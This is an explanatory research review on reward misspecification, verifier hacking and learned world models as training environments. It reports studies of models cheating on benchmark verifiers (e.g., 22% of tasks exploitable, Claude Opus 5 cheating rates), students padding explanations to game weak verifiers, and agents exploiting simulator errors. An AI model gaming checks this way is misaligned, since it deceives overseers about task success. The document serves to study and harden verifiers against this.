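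Most of these studies have to use one imperfect check to evaluate another. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this by choosing a task with an exact answer. A small program decides whether to allow or block an action from ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. The student must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could calculate which explanations were right and give each one a true score.

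They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately weakened verifiers. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it selects the worse of two explanations. The true score before this training was 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.871 |
| Citing every relevant feature, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
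| Citing enough features to settle the decision, with no penalty for extras | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The student learned to pad its explanations under the two verifiers that didn't penalize extra features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only for enough features gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, so anyone watching the reward would have thought training was going well.

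Rewarding only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage. The student almost always stated the right decision, so in 137 of 150 steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it learned nothing from them. The harm therefore depends on both the verifier's error rate and whether the verifier overrates something the student can easily do more of.

The direction of these results replicated, but the size of the effect didn't. In all ten replication runs, the student's true score was lower with the verifier that required enough features than with exact reward, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors.

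### Wrong code and tied goals in one maze

All of these are cases of reward misspecification, in which the code rewards behaviour in training that the designers wouldn't have rewarded. A single generated maze can cause both this and goal misgeneralization, in which the code gives the correct reward in every training level, but two different goals earn the same reward in those levels.

Suppose the generator writes a maze with three doors and puts the cheese in a room behind the last one. It also writes a check that returns success when the mouse is within one square of the cheese. A corridor runs along the other side of the room's wall, so a mouse in the corridor can pass the check without entering the room. The table gives the undiscounted reward for three ways of behaving.

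| Behaviour | Faulty check, last door | Correct check, last door | Faulty check, first door | Correct check, first door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand next to the cheese, even behind a wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go through the last door and eat whatever is there | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the cheese and eat it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the maze as written, all three behaviours have zero regret. A corrected check no longer rewards the mouse in the corridor, but the other two behaviours are still tied. Moving the cheese behind the first door makes the mouse that always goes to the last door fail, but the faulty check still rewards the mouse in the corridor. Only a maze with both changes separates the intended behaviour from the other two.

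Discounting makes the faulty check worse. Suppose the mouse can reach the spot in the corridor on move 8 and the cheese on move 14. With γ = 0.9, standing behind the wall earns 0.48 and eating the cheese earns 0.25. The intended behaviour now has a regret of 0.23, and training will push the mouse away from it.

Each problem can also make the other harder to detect. If nearly every generated maze leads the mouse to the cheese through the last door, a reward check that measures distance will give the right answer nearly every time, and testing it on those mazes won't reveal the fault. Counterexamples written to break this correlation come with their own reward code, which may contain new mistakes.

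### Checks that don't share the mistake

A second check can catch wrong answers that the first accepts, but only if the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. If they accept the same wrong answers, 10% still pass. When two functions read the same list, as OMNI-EPIC's reward and success check for the construction site do, the second adds almost nothing. Each check may also reject some correct answers, so using two can reject more of them than using one.

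Some checks take little compute because they run before training. Zhang sampled 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted quite accurately which tasks would later reward wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Arunkumar and colleagues found that they could predict the type of failure from selection error, whether a verifier scores explanations too high or too low, and a short pilot run. Both methods need a better verifier to compare against, which is easier to arrange for a few hundred known tasks than for thousands of new programs.

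A designer without a better check can have a model look for holes in the existing one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first measured how common such holes are by asking three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They found working exploits in 22% of the tasks. The figure was 53% for Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used test of command-line skills.

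Their repair method first moves the verifier into a separate container, where the agent can't tamper with it, and passes only the agent's output files across. Then one model attacks the verifier with full access to its code, and another writes a patch for each successful attack. Each patch has to pass a review, the patched verifier has to accept known legitimate solutions, and a fresh model has to be able to solve the task. The attacker then tries again. Relatively weak models did all this work, and stronger ones tested the results. The table gives success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

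| | Original | Separate container | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task legitimately | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs made cheating much harder and barely affected legitimate solutions. The checks on each patch seem important for preserving those solutions. When Zeng, Zhong and colleagues collected a batch of attacks and patched against them all at once without the checks, the rate of legitimate solutions fell to 83.0%.

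The last row is less comforting. A student in training doesn't usually see the verifier's code, but it gets many attempts and learns from each reward, so it may cheat more successfully than a model that cheats without help. The training algorithm also starts to reinforce an exploit after the student finds it just once.

### Telling the student what the level pays for

The two-lever conflict disappears if the student can read "pull the left lever" in one level and "pull the right lever" in the other. The levels no longer look alike, so one policy can have zero regret in both. Instead of a sentence, DiCode gives the student a list of on/off values that shows which achievements make up the current goal.

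An instruction does not solve the problem of scale, and it helps with wrong reward code only if most of the code is right. Suppose the instruction "pick up the brick" appears in 1,000 levels, and in 10 of them the code rewards the student only for touching the brick and leaving it on the ground. A student that maximizes its average return will learn the ordinary meaning and fail in those 10 levels. A regret-maximizing adversary will find them, and the student will face the same problem as with the two levers, because it cannot use the instruction to tell these levels from the correct ones. If the mistake is in all 1,000 levels, the student will learn that "pick up" means "touch" and will get no evidence from its reward that this is wrong.

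The instruction is still useful to designers because they can compare it with the code. In the construction-site task, the description uses the words "pick up" but the code tests for contact, and a reviewer can notice this mismatch without training a robot.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Training normally treats the written reward as the definition of the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent should treat it as evidence about the goal instead, an approach they called inverse reward design. The agent considers several rewards the designer might have had in mind and applies Bayes' rule:

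P(intended reward | written reward, level) ∝ P(written reward | intended reward, level) × P(intended reward)

The approach assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the levels they were thinking about. One way to express this is

P(written reward | intended reward, level) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the intended return of an agent that optimizes the written reward in that level, and β measures how careful the designer is.

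The designer might want the mouse either to eat the cheese or to go to the last door. In the maze with the cheese behind the last door, rewards written for either goal produce the same behaviour, so V is 1 in every case and the written reward is no evidence about which goal the designer had in mind. In a maze with the cheese behind the first door, a reward for eating the cheese gives a V of 1 if the designer intended that goal and 0 if the designer intended the last door. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand and β = 3, seeing that reward raises the probability of the cheese goal from 50% to about 95%.

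This addresses both problems in the table of doors. The agent doesn't fully trust the code, and it remains uncertain about goals that its training levels couldn't separate. When it later finds the cheese and the last door in different places, it can ask, or choose something acceptable under both goals.

The drawback of inverse reward design is that it makes the student cautious, and how cautious depends on the list of candidate rewards. If the list includes the opposite of every reward, no action is acceptable under all of them. None of the generated-environment systems described above trains its student with this method. Wu and colleagues also call rewards hypotheses, but they fix the measure of success first and then test which reward teaches a given task fastest. Inverse reward design is for cases where the measure of success is in doubt.

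It would also need a different model of who writes the reward, because the formula treats written rewards as a careful person's attempts to get good behaviour, while a language model repeats the same patterns. Suppose the reward code in a program reflects the intended goal 90% of the time, and two goals start out equally likely. Three programs that independently reward the same goal make it 729 times as likely as the other. If the language model copied all three from one template, the ratio is only 9, and an agent that counted them separately would be far too sure of a goal that may have come from a single mistake.

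## Whether learned world models change the answer

Someone can read a faulty line of reward code and correct it. A learned simulator, or world model, has no such lines, only a neural network that developers have trained on recordings. Running it as an environment means repeating one step:

next observation ~ P_w(· | prompt, observations and actions so far)

The symbol w stands for the network's weights, and ~ means a random draw. Suppose a researcher asks for a stone maze with cheese in the far corner. When the mouse steps right, the network generates an image of the view from one square further on. No variable stores the position of the cheese, so its position is determined only by the images.

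A level θ therefore includes the prompt or first frame, the random draws, and the network's weights. The weights are easy to overlook because all levels share them. If developers train the network further, every level changes, and a prompt in a replay store no longer produces the maze whose regret the algorithm estimated.

### Asking for a maze instead of coding it

| Task | Program | Learned simulator |
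|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Read a variable | Look at the frames |
| Repeat an episode exactly | Fix the random seed | Keep the prompt, the weights and every random draw |
| Show that the cheese is reachable | Search the possible moves | Find a successful run, which other draws may not repeat |
| Go back to a room | Use the stored layout | Redraw the room from earlier frames |
| Move the cheese | Edit the line that places it | Ask in words |
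| Reward eating the cheese | Compare two positions | Judge the pictures |

The best argument for learned simulators is that they could make it easy to move the cheese. A template allows this only if the cheese's position is a parameter, but in a learned simulator, describing the change in one sentence might be enough, even halfway through an episode. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) describe text commands that change the weather or add objects and characters while a world is running, and suggest using them to give agents more "what if" situations to learn from.

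Most of the other rows favour programs, and they matter for the theory because an algorithm needs information about the best possible return, whether the goal is reachable and whether the student reached it. A program can often provide this information exactly, while a learned simulator only generates more images.

### From Genie to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known series of learned simulators. The first, from early 2024, learned how interactive environments behave from unlabelled video, without records of players' actions, according to *Genie 4* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Genie 2 followed later that year. Its worlds lasted at most 20 seconds and did not respond in real time, according to *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (Jackson, 2025).

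Memory was an obvious weakness of these early systems. Willison (2024) describes Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft by the companies Decart and Etched. Unlike a game written in code, Oasis lost the surrounding scene and produced a new world whenever a player looked straight up or down.

Genie 3, announced in August 2025, responds in real time at 24 frames per second and 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory reaches back about one minute. An agent can directly take only a limited range of actions, and the model has trouble simulating several independent agents together.

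Parker-Holder and Fruchter also placed SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, in worlds generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals. They describe this as a test of compatibility with future training, so it isn't evidence that training there works. Dreamer 4 (2025) did train inside its own world model. It learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of play, without practising in the game itself.

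*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics, more natural human movement and steering by Gemini models. How long its worlds last is less clear. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* gives a limit of two minutes for a consistent scene, double that of Genie 3. The implied one-minute limit for Genie 3 matches that model's one-minute memory better than its several minutes of overall consistency. news.at's *Genie 4* reports that Google gives no resolution, frame rate or maximum session length, and that it warns that details and objects can change, especially in long sessions or after several edits.

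### How model error limits regret

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, work out how much return a student can lose when it trains in a simulator and then acts outside it. They assume that developers build the world model before anyone has chosen a task, so the model has to work for any reward function.

For one level and one reward, let V be a policy's return in the world and V̂ its return in the simulator. Let π* be the best policy in the world and π̂ the best in the simulator. The regret of π̂ in the world is

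V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy beats π̂ in the simulator. The regret is therefore at most the amount by which the simulator undervalues the best real policy plus the amount by which it overvalues the student's policy.

Both errors come from wrong predictions. Total variation distance measures the error of one prediction as the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in the real world. If a wall always stops the mouse in the real world but lets it through 10% of the time in the simulator, the distance at that step is 0.1.

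If each reward is between 0 and 1, the return from any state is at most 1/(1 − γ). A prediction with an error of d then changes the expected return from the next state by at most 2d/(1 − γ). The same can happen at every later step, with discounted weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying gives

|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × average prediction error of π

The average is over the situations that π reaches in the simulator, with less weight on later ones. This is a version of the simulation lemma, a classic result.

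Applying it to both π* and π̂ bounds the regret, but nobody can know either policy before choosing a task. Rigter and colleagues replace their averages with the average for an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. Writing E(θ) for that average in level θ, they get, for every reward function,

regret in the world ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × E(θ)

To keep worst-case regret low, a designer should therefore reduce the largest E(θ) by improving the model in the levels where it is worst.

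The bound is far too loose to certify a real simulator. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the factor in front of E(θ) is 39,600. The bound therefore rules out no level of regret unless the average prediction error is below about 0.25%, and guaranteeing a regret of at most 1 requires an error of about 0.0025%. In practice, the bound is useful for showing where more data would help.

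The bound rests on two assumptions. The first is that training finds the best policy in the simulator. If the student falls short by ε, the bound grows by ε. The second is that the model's internal state keeps everything from the past that it needs for its predictions. A simulator with one minute of memory violates this if the mouse saw the cheese two minutes ago. Two histories with the cheese in different places can then lead to the same internal state, and no prediction from that state can be right for both.

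### Collecting data where the model is worst

Rigter and colleagues turned the bound into an algorithm called WAKER (Weighted Acquisition of Knowledge across Environments for Robustness). It can't measure the true prediction error, so it trains several prediction networks and uses their disagreement as an estimate. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a random environment 20% of the time, and otherwise favours environments with high estimated error.
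2. An exploration policy acts in that environment. WAKER adds the recording to its data and trains the world model on it.
3. The exploration policy continues from recorded situations inside the model. The networks' disagreement along the way updates the error estimate for that environment.
4. The exploration policy trains on these imagined continuations to find situations where the networks disagree even more.

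When someone later sets a task, the researchers label the recordings with rewards, train a network to predict those rewards, and train a student entirely inside the world model.

They tested the method on simulated robots that cross uneven terrain or push coloured blocks to the right places. Since nobody knew the best achievable return, they couldn't measure regret. Instead, they ran each student in 100 random environments and averaged its 10 worst results. The table gives means over five training runs.

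| Task | WAKER | Domain randomization | Only the most complex environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.240 |
| Sort blocks with a car | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.041 |
| Walk on two legs | 818 | 749 | 543 |
| Hop on one leg | 342 | 279 | 223 |

Over all 100 environments, the averages for sorting blocks were 0.973 and 0.929, so an ordinary average would have hidden most of WAKER's advantage. The last column shows why the theory requires low error in every environment: a model trained only on the hardest one does poorly in the others. WAKER's models also made smaller errors on the worst tenth of trajectories, which supports the proposed explanation.

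The quality of exploration also mattered. When random actions replaced the exploration policy, scores fell sharply for every method, although WAKER still beat domain randomization on most tasks. For sorting blocks with a car, WAKER's worst-case score was 0.433, compared with 0.337 for domain randomization, but no method scored above 0.01 for sorting blocks without a car. WAKER also beat domain randomization when there was one more block than the model had seen (0.530 against 0.329), but not when the hopping robot encountered stairs.

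WAKER needs to collect data in a real version of every level, which in these experiments was a conventional simulator with two or three adjustable parameters. A prompt can describe a world that has no real version, and then there is nowhere to collect data to correct the model.

### Regret in the simulator and in the world

If nobody can correct the world model, the student may learn to exploit its mistakes, and regret-based training can make this worse. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* warns that an agent trained on inaccurate physics could become good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation.

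In an invented example, the mouse can reach the cheese through a long corridor on its eleventh move, and a solid wall blocks the direct route. The recordings contain few mice that pushed against walls, so in the simulator the wall gives way, and the mouse reaches the cheese on its fifth move. With γ = 0.9, the results are:

| | Simulator | World |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable return | 0.66 | 0.35 |
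| Return of "take the corridor" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Return of "walk through the wall" | 0.66 | 0 |
| Regret of "take the corridor" | 0.31 | 0 |
| Regret of "walk through the wall" | 0 | 0.35 |

The minimax regret theorem remains true of the simulated levels, and the mouse that walks into walls satisfies it in this one. The theorem covers the world only as far as the simulator is accurate. Write e(π) for |V̂(π) − V(π)|, the simulator's error about a policy's return. The decomposition used by Rigter and colleagues then gives limits in both directions for any policy π:

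world regret ≤ simulated regret + e(π*) + e(π)

world regret ≥ simulated regret − e(π̂) − e(π)

The upper limit has the same form as the bound for faulty reward code. The lower limit is useful for choosing levels. For the mouse in the corridor, the lower limit is 0.31 − 0.66 − 0 = −0.35. Because this is negative, the mouse's simulated regret is no evidence that it has anything to learn.

An algorithm that selects levels by simulated regret alone would still choose this level. If the mouse already takes the best real route in every maze, only levels that the simulator gets wrong have any regret left. Replay would concentrate on those levels until the mouse learned to walk into walls. WAKER also looks for the model's mistakes, but it uses them to decide where to collect real data, whereas replay in a fixed simulator trains the student on them.

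### A curriculum in a fixed simulator

In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) built a system in which this could happen. For each of seven games, they recorded a million steps of expert, mediocre and random play across 200 levels. They trained a world model and a reward predictor on the recordings, then froze both. In their method, IMAC, a level is a recorded starting frame plus the number of steps (between 5 and 22) to simulate from it.

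IMAC applies prioritized level replay to these levels and scores them by positive value loss, a regret estimate based on outcomes that beat the student's predictions. A wall that unexpectedly gives way is such an outcome. The table gives average returns on new levels of the real games, over three training runs.

| Game | Best method without a simulator | Simulator, random levels | Simulator, IMAC |
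|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Training in the simulator on random levels was hardly better than the best method that learned directly from the recordings, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing levels. Because the researchers tested the students in the real games, the results also show that the curriculum's benefit outweighed any harm from exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

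The setup kept those mistakes small, though, because every level began with a real frame and lasted at most 22 steps, less than a second at Genie 3's frame rate. Late in training on CoinRun, IMAC began to favour longer simulated episodes. Güzel and colleagues interpret this as a move to harder tasks as the student improved. But prediction errors accumulate over time, so longer episodes would contain more false surprises, which could also explain the shift. These results don't separate the two explanations. Replaying the favoured levels in the real game with the same actions and comparing the outcomes could do so.

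The risk also depends on what a stored level contains. IMAC keeps the starting frame and the length but not the random draws. If the wall gives way in one run out of a thousand, replaying the level will rarely reproduce the mistake. A system that also stored the random draws could reproduce it whenever the student took the same actions. If the wall gives way every time, replaying the level can reproduce the mistake whether or not the draws are stored.

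Given the lower limit on world regret, a safer score would subtract an estimate of the model's error from the simulated regret. Disagreement between networks could provide that estimate, but networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Their disagreement is also hard to compare between very different worlds. When Rigter and colleagues trained one model on both walking and block-pushing, they had to rescale the estimates for each separately. Genie's users can ask for almost any kind of world, so there are no obvious groups to rescale.

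A penalty for uncertainty would also make it harder to find distinguishing levels. If the recordings nearly always show cheese in the corner, the networks' predictions will probably differ most when it is somewhere else. An algorithm with this penalty would then drop the mazes that could show that a mouse has learned to run to the corner rather than to the cheese.

### Judging success from pictures

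A simulator that produces only images gives no reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" and simulates only what follows from the agent's actions. Something else must therefore supply the goal and judge whether the agent has reached it.

Güzel and colleagues trained their reward predictor on rewards that the original games had recorded. Rigter and colleagues labelled their recordings with a reward function they already had. A world generated from a one-sentence description has neither recorded rewards nor a reward function, but a model that understands images can judge the frames instead. In a Genie 4 demonstration described by news.at, an agent based on Gemini watches the simulated images, breaks a goal into steps and checks its own progress.

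Even a fairly accurate judge can give most of its rewards to failures when success is rare. Suppose the mouse eats the cheese in 1% of its attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of real successes and 5% of failures. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

The other 85% of the rewards go to whatever the mouse did in attempts that only looked successful. This problem is worst on hard levels, which both regret and learnability are supposed to find.

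In simulated video, the judge's mistakes can also combine with the simulator's. The cheese disappears from the picture when the mouse eats it, but it may also disappear if the mouse turns away for long enough and the simulator redraws the corner without it. A judge that compares the frames before and after could count both as eating the cheese, and the mouse could learn to look away from the cheese and back again. In a program, someone could check by reading the cheese's position, but in simulated video there is no hidden fact about whether the mouse ate the cheese, so the judge's standard partly defines the goal.

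A learned reward can also contain a proxy goal before the student starts training. In CoinRun, the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In recordings of ordinary levels, the reward therefore arrives when the character reaches both the coin and the end, so a reward predictor trained on them could learn to reward either. Testing the predictor on new levels from the same generator wouldn't show which one it had learned, because the coin is at the end there too.

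If a designer then edited the first frame to move the coin to the middle, a predictor that had learned to reward reaching the end would still do so, even though the level should distinguish the two goals. A student that stopped at the coin would have high regret, and regret-based selection would train it to run past the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward in distinguishing levels is correct, but there is little reason to expect that from a predictor trained without such levels. The remedy is to include labelled examples of the coin in unusual places in the predictor's training data.

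Combining programs with learned simulators could avoid some of these problems. Li and colleagues list "neural-symbolic" environments among promising research directions. In the mouse example, a program could store the walls and the cheese, decide the result of each move and calculate the reward, while a neural network drew the scene. Regret and success would then be as easy to check as in any other program. But someone would have to write rules for everything that affects the reward, and the possible levels would again depend on what the program can represent.
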